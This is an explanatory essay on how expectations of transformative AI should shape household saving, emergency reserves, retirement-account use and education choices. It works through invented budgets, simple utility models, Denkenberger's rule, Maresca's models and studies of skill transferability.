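A household becomes insolvent when it can't pay its debts as they fall due. In an invented example, a couple take home $4,000 and $3,000 a month and have $6,000 in savings. The higher earner loses their job, receives $1,600 a month in benefits for six months, and eventually finds a job that pays 25% less.

| Per month | Before | On benefits | Benefits ended | New job |
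|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-home income | $7,000 | $4,600 | $3,000 | $6,000 |
| Mortgage | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Car and student loans | $900 | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| Food, utilities, insurance, health care | $2,300 | $2,300 | $2,300 | $2,300 |
| Everything else | $900 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Left over | $500 | −$1,000 | −$2,600 | $400 |

The couple cut every optional expense immediately, but their savings still run out after six months, just as the benefits end. After that, they are short each month by more than their mortgage payment. If the new job starts after nine months, they are $7,800 behind by then. Paying that off at $400 a month would take more than a year and a half, even if they spent money only on essentials, and most lenders won't wait that long.

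They could sell the house. Suppose they recently bought it for $400,000 with a $40,000 deposit and still owe $355,000. If many of their neighbours work in the same declining industry, the price might have dropped 15% to $340,000. After selling costs of 6%, they would receive $319,600, which is $35,400 less than they owe. Including the deposit and the $5,000 they have repaid, they would have lost $80,400.

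A couple with the same income and the same $6,000, but with a mortgage of $1,600 a month and other loan payments of $300, would have $400 a month left over while the benefits lasted and be $1,200 a month short afterwards. Their money would run out after 13 months instead of six, so they could turn down a bad job offer in the fourth month or finish a course.

Cheaper goods would help only partly, because the debts are fixed in dollars. If AI cut the cost of essentials by 30%, the first couple would still be $1,910 a month short once their benefits ended. Public support could close the gap completely. The extra $600 a week paid in 2020 comes to $2,600 a month, which would cover their whole shortfall even without any fall in prices, but they can't know whether a government will pay it.

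### Whether to bring experiences forward

People can also be unprepared because they have put off things they would have wanted to do before transformative AI arrived. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* advises readers to take the family trip to Italy now, because by 2040 they may be dead if AI goes badly, and if it goes well they will be so much richer that the money they saved by staying home will add little to their lives. It concludes that people in their thirties or younger will usually benefit more from spending a dollar today than after 2050.

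One reply is that if AI goes well, the trip will become cheap too. Someone who will be rich and healthy in 2040 can go to Italy then, so they lose little by waiting. Going now still gives them an extra holiday with money they would hardly miss later, but that is a much weaker reason to go than the fear of never going.

Both arguments assume that savings will stop mattering. In "Early without support", someone might need the money spent on the trip to pay for housing. If the couple with the large mortgage had spent their $6,000 on Italy, they would have missed a payment in the first month after the layoff instead of the seventh. In "Late", people can still visit Italy years from now, and $6,000 invested at 5% would grow to about $25,900 in thirty years.

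How soon to take a trip depends on what could prevent it later. Suppose someone wants to travel with their 80-year-old mother, and each year there is a 10% chance that she dies or becomes too frail. If they wait five years, the chance that it will be too late is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The planner in the earlier example put only 10% on "Early, savings irrelevant", and extinction is just part of that. The mother's age is therefore a better reason to go soon than anything about AI, and it applies in all four futures.

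The post similarly urges people to spend time with elderly relatives now and says that hiking the Andes can wait. Postponing the hike is reasonable for a healthy 30-year-old, but a 62-year-old with a worsening knee should probably hike now, because waiting would mean betting that AI will improve medicine in time. Parents can't postpone a camping trip with a six-year-old for ten years and have the same trip. A museum tour, a better car or a new kitchen can usually wait.

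Many of the things that can't wait are cheap. A weekend with a grandparent may require a train ticket and two days off work, so a person can bring it forward without being less prepared to lose their job. An expensive trip is harder to justify for someone with large debts and little savings, unless it depends on a person or an ability they may soon lose.

### Comparing the two mistakes

To compare the mistakes fairly, a planner should count only losses that another plan would have prevented. A worker whose occupation disappears may lose a year or more of pay however well they prepared, so that loss isn't regret in the sense used here. The forced sale does count, because the couple could have avoided it by buying a cheaper house.

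The losses also have to be compared at the same age. The person who skipped ten years of saving was $75,500 short at 40, which would have grown to $256,000 by 65. If the couple are also 40, their $80,400 loss on the house is close to that $75,500. Both mistakes brought some benefit, since the person had more to spend and the couple had a larger house.

Suppose someone can guard against only one of these losses. If a dollar matters equally in both cases, they should guard against the forced sale if they think early AI has more than about a 48% chance of causing it, and against the lost savings otherwise. But a dollar matters more to a household living on $3,000 a month than to a 40-year-old with a steady job. The threshold falls to 32% if it matters twice as much, and to 24% if it matters three times as much.

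The person who put 10% on each early future and 40% on each of the others might expect to lose their job before they were ready in half of the "Gradual" cases. Leaving out "Early, savings irrelevant", that makes 30 of the remaining 90 percentage points, or 33%. This is so close to the thresholds that neither mistake can clearly be ignored. The calculation is also simplified, because someone who lost their job in 2036 would also miss the retirement savings.

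Heavy debts are risky even if AI comes late. The Labor Department counted 7.4 million Americans who lost their jobs to closures and cutbacks between 2023 and 2025, when hardly any employers were blaming AI. That is 4 to 5% of workers in three years, and a mortgage lasts 25 or 30 years. Keeping debts low also protects people in ordinary recessions, whereas giving up a pension pays off only if they never need the money.

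The mistakes also differ in how much time they leave to fix them. The 40-year-old saver can still catch up by saving an extra $5,400 a year. The couple have to find their money within months, when it is harder to borrow, to find work and perhaps to sell their house for a good price. They can prevent the worst of the damage fairly cheaply before the layoff but can do little after it.

Which mistake is worse depends on a person's age and debts. A 28-year-old renter with no savings could fall behind on bills within weeks of losing a job, but has no house to lose, and saving a few months' expenses would fix the problem. For them, decades of skipped saving may be the greater danger. A 58-year-old with a paid-off house has no mortgage to worry about but may not find another job. Only 57% of workers aged 55 to 64 who lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 were working again by January 2026. A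 45-year-old with a large mortgage, a declining occupation and most of their savings locked in a pension has the most to fear from early AI.

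## Deciding how much to save

Two colleagues can agree that AI will take over most paid work in the 2030s and still change their saving in opposite directions, because they disagree about how useful their savings will be afterwards. One expects to be either dead or rich by then, and spends more now. The other expects to be out of work with rent to pay, and saves as much as possible.

The marginal utility of a dollar is the welfare that one extra dollar adds. To value a dollar of saving, a planner estimates its marginal utility in each future, multiplies by that future's probability and adds up the results. The dollar is worth nothing if humanity goes extinct. It is worth little in a future of shared plenty, because people already have most of what money could buy them. There may be exceptions. In *Rational retirement plans*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter imagines AI curing most diseases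 and even ageing, with a waiting list that favours the rich as well as the very sick. For a few years, whether someone lives could then depend on their savings. If people lose their work to AI and get no public support, an extra dollar is worth a great deal because it pays for food or rent.

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that belief in early AI should raise interest rates whether people expect it to go well or badly. A 2025 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?*, explains why. People who expect to be much richer want to borrow against their future income, and people who expect to die want to spend what they have. Either way they save less, so borrowers must offer more interest to attract lenders.

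Fear of nuclear war seems to have reduced saving. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compared twenty rich countries between 1981 and 1984. The private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower with a 10% rise in the share of people who thought a world war was likely. That effect is suspiciously large for a comparison of so few countries, which also differed in many other ways.

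Fear of losing a job can lead people to save more. *Expecting to Lose Your Job Makes You Save More* (University of Copenhagen, 2025) describes research by Ida Maria Hartmann and Søren Leth-Petersen on Danish workers. Those who thought they were more likely to become unemployed were also more likely to have savings they could access quickly and to belong to an unemployment insurance fund. Many overestimated the risk, but their expectations still helped predict who would lose a job.

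People can save against a layoff only if they have money to spare. In the survey that linked worry about AI to lower expected saving, 35% of workers who could afford less than a year earlier expected their saving rate to fall, compared with 11% of those who could afford as much as before. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston brief also found that worrying about AI and being able to afford less reinforced each other. Some of these workers may have had good reason to save more but been unable to.

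### A household with two periods

A simple model shows how these motives combine. A household earns y now and will earn zᵢ later if future i occurs, which has probability pᵢ. It saves s now and spends everything it has later. If savings earn no interest and the household cares equally about both periods, the best amount to save satisfies

u′(y − s) = Σ pᵢ × u′(zᵢ + s)

where u′ is marginal utility. The left side is what the household gives up by saving one more unit, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Futures in which savings are irrelevant add nothing to the right side. If the left side is larger even when s is zero, the household should save nothing.

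Suppose welfare rises with the logarithm of spending, so that marginal utility is 1 divided by spending. A household that earns 100 now and 50 later chooses its savings, s, so that 1/(100 − s) = 1/(50 + s). It saves 25 now and spends 75 in each period.

Now suppose the household sees a 40% chance that savings will be irrelevant. The right side shrinks to 0.6/(50 + s), and the best amount to save falls by three quarters, to 6.25. The drop is this large because the household was saving only to top up an income of 50 that it would have anyway. If the 40% chance is instead of a future in which the household earns 1,000, the best amount rises only to about 7.6, so treating shared plenty like extinction makes little difference here.

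The other 60% need not all be normal. Suppose 20 of those 60 points belong to a future in which the household has no later income at all. The condition becomes

1/(100 − s) = 0.4/(50 + s) + 0.2/s

and the answer returns to exactly 25. A household that reached this future with savings of 25 would have nothing else to live on. Each extra unit would be worth three times as much to it as to a household spending 75. A 20% chance of that is enough to cancel the effect of a 40% chance that savings are useless.

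Later income also matters when it is missing for reasons other than AI. A household that will have none in any future, perhaps because its country pays no state pension, saves 50 in the ordinary case. A 40% chance that savings are irrelevant cuts this only to 37.5, and even at 90% the household should still save about 9. A household expecting 50 later should stop saving once the chance reaches 50%. So someone with a secure public pension who has stopped saving and a freelancer without one who keeps saving may both be acting sensibly on the same forecast.

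The person who put 10% on each of the two early futures and 40% on each of the others can use the same equation. If their later income would be 50 under both "Gradual" and "Late", they should save about 28, slightly more than if they didn't take AI into account.

These results depend on how much people dislike being poor. If marginal utility is 1 divided by the square of spending, so that hardship matters more, the ordinary household still saves 25. The 40% chance of irrelevance then cuts its saving to about 15 instead of 6, and adding the 20% chance of no later income raises it to 34. More cautious people should therefore respond less to the chance that savings will be useless and more to the chance that they will have no other income.

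A household may not know whether to include that 20% chance of losing all income in its calculation. With log utility again, if it saves 25 when the danger isn't real and 6.25 would have been best, the expected loss is equivalent to cutting this period's spending by about 5%. If it saves 6.25 when the danger is real, the loss is equivalent to a cut of about 16%. A household that can't decide between the two should therefore lean towards the larger amount.

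### Denkenberger's rule

David Denkenberger, an engineer who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, has proposed a rule that needs only one probability. You estimate the chance that transformative AI will *not* have arrived by the year you plan to retire, and save that fraction of what you would save if AI weren't coming. Based on the rough figures derived earlier from the expert panel, a 52-year-old retiring in 2039 would save about 80% of the normal amount, and a 26-year-old retiring in 2065 about 40%.

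The two-period household can test the rule, with log utility and a current income of 100.

| What the household expects later | Best saving | Denkenberger's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 50 for certain | 25 | 25 |
| 60% income of 50, 40% savings irrelevant | 6.25 | 15 |
| 40% income of 50, 20% no income, 40% savings irrelevant | 25 | 10 |
| No income for certain | 50 | 50 |
| 60% no income, 40% savings irrelevant | 37.5 | 30 |

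The rule gives 10 in the third row because transformative AI is what removes the income, so the chance that it hasn't arrived is only 40%.

If AI's only effect is to make savings irrelevant, the rule saves too much for a household with a large later income and too little for a household with no later income. It works well for households in between. If X is the chance that savings will matter, the rule is exactly right when later income is 100X/(2 + X), which is about 23 when X is 60%. The rule also does better when savings have time to grow. If savings doubled in value, a household expecting 50 later would normally save 37.5. With a 40% chance that savings won't matter, it should save 21.9, and the rule gives 22.5.

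The third row shows a more serious failure. Under the rule, people save less as they become surer that AI will take their income, when they should save more. Denkenberger makes exceptions for people who expect AI to take their job soon and for people whose employers add generous contributions. He thinks savings are worth more to the first group, though being able to change direction quickly is probably worth more still. His first calculations also suggested that people would need somewhat more savings than the rule allows to be as confident as usual of not running out of money.

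With those exceptions, the rule suits someone who has a safe job and will have a modest pension. A 35-year-old accountant with no other income should use the longer calculation, or just keep saving the normal amount.

### A race for wealth

In the two-period model, a household's later income doesn't depend on what it saves. Maresca (2025) drops that assumption in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the paper's scenario, AI replaces all human labour on the day it arrives. The wages people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI, and richer households control more of it.

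A household's share of AI labour is proportional to (k/K)^λ, where k is its wealth when AI arrives and K is the average household's wealth. λ sets how much wealth matters. If λ is 0, every household gets the same share, as though the government had given each worker an AI that earned their old wage. If λ is 1, a household 10% richer than another gets 10% more AI labour, and if λ is 4, it gets about 46% more. A household with no wealth gets nothing whenever λ is above 0, which puts it in "Early without support".

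Owning capital therefore brings two rewards: the ordinary return, and a larger claim on all the wages AI will earn. In the model, the second reward adds this term to the value of saving another unit:

p × (λ/k) × Σ βⁱ wᵢ u′(cᵢ)

Here p is the chance that AI arrives next year, and λ/k is how much one more unit of wealth enlarges the household's share. The sum is the welfare value of the wages wᵢ in every later year, with β making distant years count a little less. The term disappears if λ is 0 or if AI has no chance of arriving.

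Maresca ran the model with two timelines. One was based on forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, who studied the question at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the other on Metaculus, a forecasting website. These are the interest rates in the first year:

| Timeline and type of loan | Equal shares (λ = 0) | Shares follow wealth (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, one-year | 3.05% | 9.85% |
| Metaculus, one-year | 3.07% | 16.34% |
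| Cotra, thirty-year | 7.21% | 12.22% |
| Metaculus, thirty-year | 5.66% | 12.47% |

More saving usually pushes interest rates down, but not in this case, because only capital gives a household a claim on AI labour. Someone who lends money gives up the claim that money could have bought, so they want compensation. The return on capital does fall as people build up more of it, but they accept the lower return because they also get the claim.

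The rule for dividing the proceeds of AI affects saving even more. When wealthier households get larger shares, households begin by saving around 80% of everything the economy produces. If shares are equal instead, saving is negative for the first 5 to 12 years, because households expect to be richer and run down their capital. The timelines and the technology are the same in both cases.

All households in Maresca's model start with the same wealth and make the same choices, so when they all save more, their shares of wealth stay the same and they have cut their spending for nothing. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. A single household that refused to save more would fall behind the others.

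Maresca calls the saving rates extreme, and several of the model's assumptions push them up. Every household believes the same forecast, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30% when AI arrives. The total amount of AI labour is fixed, so one household can gain only if another loses, although in reality people could build more of it. The model also leaves out the possibility that households' savings might pay for data centres and bring AI's arrival forward. Maresca notes that most real households probably expect life to continue much as it is. A family that expects change can therefore build up its claim on AI labour without competing against everybody else, and has no reason to copy an 80% saving rate.

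A newer paper by Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), reaches a very different result for interest rates. In its model, households differ from one another and growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

If AI can lower safe interest rates, low rates are also compatible with an early arrival. This weakens Chow and colleagues' conclusion, based on the low rates on 30- to 50-year loans in 2023, that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or the markets were badly wrong. A saver can't infer from a poor bank rate that AI is far off.

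### Pay that shrinks every year

*How to Die Optimally* (2026) is a short, deliberately irreverent interactive paper that Grislain wrote with two economist friends after they discussed what happens to wages when machines get good enough. AI models did most of the work of turning the idea into a finished text. The paper leaves out the rest of the economy and models one person whose pay falls by a constant percentage each year. That person needs a minimum amount to live on, and chooses how much to spend and how long to make the money last.

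A simplified example shows why saving early matters. Suppose someone needs 40 a year and earns 100 this year, with pay then falling by 10% a year. If they spend everything they earn, their pay covers their needs for nine years. If they live on 40 from the start and save the rest, their money lasts nearly 23 years with no return on their savings, and 36 years with a 5% return after inflation.

If savings earn more than a critical rate of return, a person who spends only the bare minimum never runs out of money. That rate is the minimum multiplied by the yearly fall in pay, divided by the difference between starting pay and the minimum. With a minimum of 40, starting pay of 100 and a 10% yearly fall, it is 40 × 10% / 60, or about 6.7%. Grislain et al. call the line between running out and never running out the "immortality frontier". In their full model the person also cares about living well,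 so the best plan is usually to spend more than the minimum and give up some of the years that the minimum would have funded.

Waiting to save makes the money run out sooner in this model, because the person saves nothing in the years of highest pay, when they could have saved most. If they spend everything for the first five years and then cut back to 40, the money lasts about 14 years in total without interest, instead of nearly 23.

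But the person in the model knows exactly how fast their pay will fall, and nobody helps them. Someone who followed this plan in a "Late" future would have needlessly lived on 40% of their pay. Their pay also starts falling at once in the model, whereas demand for the work of tellers and weavers grew for long periods. The model is most useful to somebody whose pay has already begun to fall, such as a freelance translator who has lost a tenth of their work in each of the last two years.

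### How much later income to count on

To use any of these models, a household has to guess its future income and bills. In *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?*, Varghese, who edits the personal finance pages of Gulf News in Dubai, warns against assuming that cheaper goods will leave households better off. Varghese imagines a worker whose monthly bills fall by 100 dirhams because of AI, but whose pay falls by 400 because they get fewer shifts, leaving them with 300 dirhams less to live on each month.

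Rent may not fall much. Robots could make it cheaper to build a block of flats, but rent near a good school still depends on how many homes there are and how many families want them.

Elon Musk has proposed a "universal high income" for a world with little paid work. Varghese asks what a migrant worker in the United Arab Emirates who plans to retire abroad should put in their budget for it. The worker doesn't know which country would pay, whether they would qualify, how much they would get or when it would begin. Varghese advises people to keep saving until they can put a figure on the new income or the lower costs.

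Leaving out uncertain public support is sensible for a main plan but slightly too strict for the equation. Support with a 30% chance of arriving should still get 30% of the weight, as a separate future with its own later income. Averaging it into every future would be a mistake. A certain 15 and a 30% chance of 50 have the same average, but the second leaves someone with nothing seven times in ten, which matters under log utility.

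### What to fund first

The first priority is usually to contribute enough to a retirement plan to get any employer match. A commenter in *Rational retirement plans* points out that a worker who contributes less is in effect taking a pay cut.

An employer's 401(k) match can be worth taking even for someone who expects to need the money soon. Suppose a worker puts $1,000 of pay into a traditional 401(k), where income tax is due on withdrawal, and the employer adds $500. If the worker withdraws the $1,500 early, a 22% income tax and the 10% penalty leave $1,020. Taking the original $1,000 as pay would have left $780 after the same income tax. Some employers take back part of their contribution from people who leave within the first few years, so a worker who expects AI to eliminate their job soon has reason to check the plan's rules.

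After any employer match, the next priority is an accessible reserve, meaning savings that can be spent at once without penalty. This comes before further long-term saving because a household with no cash may have to borrow at a high rate or sell something at a bad time. If there is no match, the reserve comes first. Even with a match, a household with no cash should first set aside at least one month's expenses, since the worker may not be able to withdraw money from a 401(k) while still employed.

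Any remaining savings can go into tax-advantaged long-term accounts. The two-period calculation covers all three uses together. Someone who decides to save 20% of their pay might put 5% into the plan to get the full match and 15% into the reserve until it is full, then switch the 15% to long-term accounts.

### How large a reserve

A household's own numbers give a more useful savings target than the common advice to keep three or six months' expenses. The target is essential monthly spending multiplied by the number of months the household might go without the lost pay, minus any other income it would receive in that time. Dividing the result by essential monthly spending gives the reserve in months.

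For every job lost, each of these invented American households receives $1,600 a month in benefits for six months. The couple is the one from the previous section that had a large mortgage and ran out of savings.

| Household | Essential spending per month | Months without the pay | Other income | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single renter finds similar work | $3,000 | 9 | $9,600 | $17,400, or 5.8 months |
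| Single renter retrains first | $3,000 | 15 | $9,600 | $35,400, or 11.8 months |
| Couple, one job lost | $5,600 | 9 | $36,600 | $13,800, or 2.5 months |
| Couple, both jobs lost | $5,600 | 9 | $19,200 | $31,200, or 5.6 months |

A second income protects the couple more than any realistic amount of saving, unless both partners lose their jobs at the same time. The last row is the better guide for couples who work for the same firm or in the same declining occupation. Retraining doubles the reserve the single renter needs, because rent continues after the benefits end at six months.

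The number of months is the hardest part to estimate. Goldman's early finding that people displaced from AI-exposed jobs took about a month longer to find work is a reason to add a month. The single renter would need another $3,000 to cover it. Someone whose skills are in demand in several industries could assume less than nine months. Colleagues' experience can also inform the estimate. In a second Danish study, which combined official records with answers from more than 11,000 people, Hartmann found that workers seem to treat a job loss among colleagues, relatives or former classmates as a warning about their own job, and become more careful.

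Cutting regular spending leaves more to save each month and also reduces the reserve you need. Someone who takes home $5,000 a month and spends $4,500 needs $27,000 to cover six months, which takes four and a half years to save. If they cut their spending to $4,000, they need $24,000 and can save it in two years. They will also be used to living on less by the time they need to. A commenter in the retirement discussion makes a similar point about not growing attached to a way of living that would later stop you from changing course.

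A person can start saving for old age before building the longest possible reserve. The renter could first save enough for six months, then divide new savings between the remaining six months and a pension. The money for the later months is less likely to be needed, and in some countries it can be kept in a retirement account.

### Reaching long-term savings early

People with short timelines often avoid retirement accounts because they don't want to lock money away. Jeff Kaufman, the pathogen researcher who keeps saving despite expecting large changes from AI, replied to them in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024). He isn't a financial adviser, and he describes American rules as of February 2024.

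His main example is the Roth 401(k), a workplace account for money that has already been taxed. Growth is tax-free, but there are usually penalties for withdrawing it before age 59½. But workers can withdraw their own contributions without tax or penalty if they first move the account into a Roth IRA, a similar account held outside the employer's plan. They may have to leave the company or get its permission before moving it.

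Gains are harder to withdraw, though there are exceptions for various kinds of hardship. Another exception lets people take a series of roughly equal payments before age 59½. They must keep to the schedule for at least five years or until they reach that age, whichever is longer, so it suits someone who has permanently lost their income better than someone between jobs. A worker who leaves an employer in or after the year they turn 55 can also usually withdraw from that employer's 401(k) without the penalty.

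The tax advantage is larger than it looks, because capital gains tax also applies to growth that only keeps up with inflation. If $10,000 grows for twenty years at 4% a year above 3% inflation, a 15% tax on the gain at the end takes about 21% of the real gain, and higher inflation would increase that share.

Retirement accounts also protect savings in ways that matter after a layoff. Kaufman reports that bankruptcy leaves about the first $1.5 million in these accounts untouched, and that a 401(k), though not an IRA, is safe from someone who wins a lawsuit against the owner. Programmes that help only people with little money generally ignore retirement accounts but count ordinary savings. A displaced worker with $35,400 in the bank might have to spend most of it before qualifying for help, while one with half of it in a retirement account might qualify sooner. Kaufman expects future eligibility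 rules to mostly ignore retirement savings too.

An American can therefore keep the first six months of a reserve in a bank account and count Roth contributions as the next six. Because of annual limits, it may take a few years to pay in that much. Kaufman advises against using these accounts for money someone plans to spend soon, such as a deposit on a house.

In Britain, most people can't touch a private pension before 55, and the age rises to 57 in April 2028, so a 40-year-old needs to keep the whole reserve outside it. In the United Arab Emirates, many foreign workers receive a lump sum when they leave an employer, just as their pay stops. But as Varghese notes, whatever they spend while looking for work is no longer there for retirement.

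Access rules can change a plan as much as a forecast does. For the 38-year-old with $10,000 to divide, the minimax-regret split put about $5,450 in savings because $10,000 in the locked pension would be worth only $4,000 to them if AI came early. If they could withdraw from the pension at any time for a 10% penalty, it would be worth $9,000 in that case. The amount in savings would then fall to about $1,670, and the largest regret would fall from about $2,730 to about $830.

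## Deciding what to learn and for how long

A saver who misjudges when transformative AI will arrive can usually get the money back, sometimes minus a penalty. But people can recover the money and years they put into a course only through higher pay, which has to last long enough to make up for both.

Suppose a one-year course costs $40,000 in fees and lost pay, then raises earnings by $10,000 a year for 35 years. If the extra pay is certain, it totals $350,000. With a 5% chance each year that it disappears for good, perhaps because AI can now do what the course taught, the expected total falls to about $158,000. At 20% a year, it falls to about $40,000, so the student only breaks even.

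The expected total is

B × (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − q)ᴺ) / q

where B is the extra pay per year, q is the yearly chance that it disappears, and N is the number of years it would otherwise last. The formula counts from graduation and doesn't discount later income. When N is large, the risk at which a course breaks even is close to B / (B + C), where C is its cost. Here that is 10,000 / 50,000, or 20%.

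A 5% discount rate cuts the total about as much as a 5% yearly risk does, and applying both reduces it to about $92,000.

The hardest number to choose is q. In the Forethought essay, Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in the next five years, which is equivalent to 4.4% a year. But the extra pay could vanish well before or after transformative AI arrives. The extra pay is also the difference between the student's income with the course and without it, so the course could become more valuable if AI pushed down pay in the job the student would otherwise have had.

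### Short courses and evening classes

The risk also applies during study, so a longer course is more likely to lose its value before it raises the student's pay. Counting from enrolment means multiplying the formula by (1 − q) once for each year of study. The three invented courses below each raise pay for 35 years. The four-year course costs four times as much as the one-year course and adds four times as much pay. The evening course teaches the same material as the one-year course, but the student keeps their job and pays only the $12,000 in fees.

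| Course | Cost | Extra pay per year | Expected gain at 5% yearly risk | Expected gain at 20% | Breaks even at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, full-time | $40,000 | $10,000 | $111,000 | −$8,000 | 17% |
| Four years, full-time | $160,000 | $40,000 | $356,000 | −$94,000 | 13% |
| Two years of evenings | $12,000 | $10,000 | $131,000 | $14,000 | 29% |

Evening study remains worthwhile at a higher risk than the other options because students keep their pay, and lost pay makes up most of the cost of studying full-time. The table leaves out the two years of evenings they give up. The figures also assume that every student finishes, but someone who sees the occupation collapsing and leaves the four-year course after one year saves most of the remaining cost.

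Todd (2025) gives similar advice. He thinks fast and unpredictable change makes long training less attractive, but he doesn't object to training that takes one or two years. He also sees a case for graduate study if the student can do useful work while studying, expects AI to progress slowly, or has no good alternative.

### How much a deadline takes from a long project

Ord applied this kind of reasoning to his own work. After publishing *The Precipice*, he believed that transformative AI was too close to justify writing another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight. A book takes about five years to have an effect, counting the time to plan it, sell it to a publisher, write it and wait for readers. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that AI arrives first, the book would still have 80% of the expected value it would have had without that risk.

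He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, as a PhD or a major career change might, it will still be their best option about half the time after accounting for AI. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can lose a lot of value and still be the best.

The chance that transformative AI arrives early reduces the value of a qualification more than the value of Ord's book, because the book's payoff comes at about the five-year mark, while a qualification's extra pay is spread over decades and could stop at any point. If the chance of AI arriving is a steady 4.4% a year, a qualification that takes five years and then brings 35 years of extra pay keeps only about 40% of the value it would have without that risk. It may still be worthwhile if that value was nine times its cost. Ord was also weighing benefits to the world,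 whereas a student bears the loss personally and could still have a loan to repay if AI arrives in the fourth year.

### General and specific skills

General skills, unlike specific ones, keep their value when a person changes employer or occupation. The economist Gary Becker made this distinction famous in the 1960s when he asked who would pay for training. Employers have little reason to teach skills that workers can take to a competitor, so workers tend to pay for general training themselves, through fees or lower wages. Employers are more willing to pay for training that is useful only to them. For someone worried that transformative AI will arrive early, a course that the employer pays for carries less financial risk, even though the skills may be useless elsewhere.

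The best evidence on which kind of education keeps its value longer compares general schooling with vocational schooling, which prepares students for a particular occupation. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Life-Cycle* (Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues, 2015) used a survey from the mid-1990s of men aged 16 to 65 in 11 countries with large vocational systems. At 16, men with a general education were 6.9 percentage points less likely to have a job than men with a vocational one. The gap narrowed by 2.1 points with every ten years of age, and after about 49 the men with a general education were more likely to have a job.

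Because the survey interviewed people of different ages at one time, older graduates of general schools might do better simply because those schools were once more selective and their students more able. Adjusting for scores on a literacy test only moved the crossover to 54. In a separate German survey of 118,604 men, the pattern held both among men in the same group of occupations and after the researchers left out jobs that involve a lot of standing or heavy lifting, so physical wear can't explain it.

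As a further check, Hanushek and colleagues used Austrian records to compare 3,417 men whose workplaces had closed with 21,504 similar men who had kept their jobs. They had no data on schooling, so they used blue-collar work as a rough sign of vocational training. After a closure, blue-collar men under 50 did better at staying employed than white-collar men, but blue-collar men aged 50 to 55 did worse.

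These results favour general education for a long career, but its advantage comes late. A 16-year-old today will be 49 in 2059. If AI ends most paid work in the 2040s, they will have had the slow start but not the later advantage.

With future income discounted at 3% a year, lifetime earnings from general education were worth 24% more than those from vocational education in Germany and 6% more in Denmark, but 8% less in Switzerland. The two would be equal at a discount rate of 9.6% in Germany and 5.4% in Denmark. A constant yearly chance of AI ending everyone's pay would work like extra discounting, so general education would stay ahead as long as that chance was below about 6% in Germany and 2.3% in Denmark. At the 4.4% derived from Ord, general education would still be worth more in Germany but not in Denmark.

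Hanushek and colleagues suggest that general education pays more where the economy changes faster. It paid less in Switzerland, which had grown at about half the rate of the other two countries they compared. AI could therefore make adaptability more valuable, but it could also shorten the time people have to use it.

### How quickly technical skills age

Skills that many employers want can still go out of date. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, compared online job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it was absent in 2007 or at least 20 times as common in 2019. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs asked for at least one new skill, compared with fewer than 20% in education and law.

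In pay data for American graduates from 2009 to 2017, those who had studied computing or engineering earned about 45% more than graduates in most other subjects early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. The pay advantage of a business degree fell from 38% to 20%, while the relative pay of natural and social science graduates rose with age.

Deming and Noray explain this as a race between learning and obsolescence. In their model, a worker's pay in year t of a career is

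w × (H + (t − 1)a) × (1 − d)ᵗ⁻¹

where w is the career's basic wage, H is what the worker learned in school, a is what they learn each year on the job, and d is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose someone adds 5% of their original knowledge every year. After 20 years they would earn twice their starting pay if no tasks changed. They would earn about a third more than they started on if 2% of tasks changed each year, and 28% less if 5% did. In the model, workers can escape such a fall by moving to a career that changes more slowly.

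Computing graduates were still well ahead at 50, so this isn't a reason to avoid technical subjects. High early pay even suits someone who expects AI to cut careers short, because they get more of the benefit before that happens. But the study ends before AI could write useful software, and beginners can earn that early pay only if employers are still hiring them.

### Moving to a neighbouring occupation

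Most skills help with a certain kind of task, such as negotiating or repairing machines, so they are useful in several occupations but not in all. Gathmann and Schönberg (2010), in *How general is human capital*, used data on the tasks people perform in each occupation to measure how transferable skills are. They found that skills transfer between occupations more easily than earlier researchers had thought. People tended to switch to jobs with similar tasks, and the more experience they had, the more similar the tasks were.

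Skill at particular tasks accounted for up to 52% of the growth in workers' wages. *How General Is Human Capital* (2007), an earlier version of the study, attributed to it at least 40% of university graduates' wage growth over ten years and at least 25% for workers with mid-level qualifications. A displaced bookkeeper who moves to a job with similar tasks can therefore keep much of what they have learned from experience, but would lose most of it by becoming a gardener.

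Planning to move into a neighbouring job works if that job survives. The Goldman Sachs study of earlier waves of technology found that a technology that eliminates a job can also reduce the value of the worker's skills elsewhere. Goldman's first results on jobs exposed to AI cover too little time to show which skills helped people recover their pay.

### Todd's tests for a skill

In a 2025 article, Todd suggests four tests for whether AI will make a skill more valuable. He recommends skills that pass at least two and ideally all four.

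| Test | A skill that passes | A skill that fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI finds it hard | Building a company over several years | Routine translation |
| Using AI creates a need for it | Wiring data centres | Tailoring suits by hand |
| People would buy much more if it were cheaper | Health care | Filing a yearly tax return |
| Other people can't learn it quickly | A specialised electrical trade | Waiting tables |

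Passing one test may not be enough for unusually fast pay growth. Todd expects restaurants to need more waiters as people grow richer, but new waiters can train quickly, so he doubts their pay will grow that fast. AI can't easily copy a Neapolitan tailor's work, but it doesn't create a need for it, so the tailor's pay would probably rise only as fast as incomes in general.

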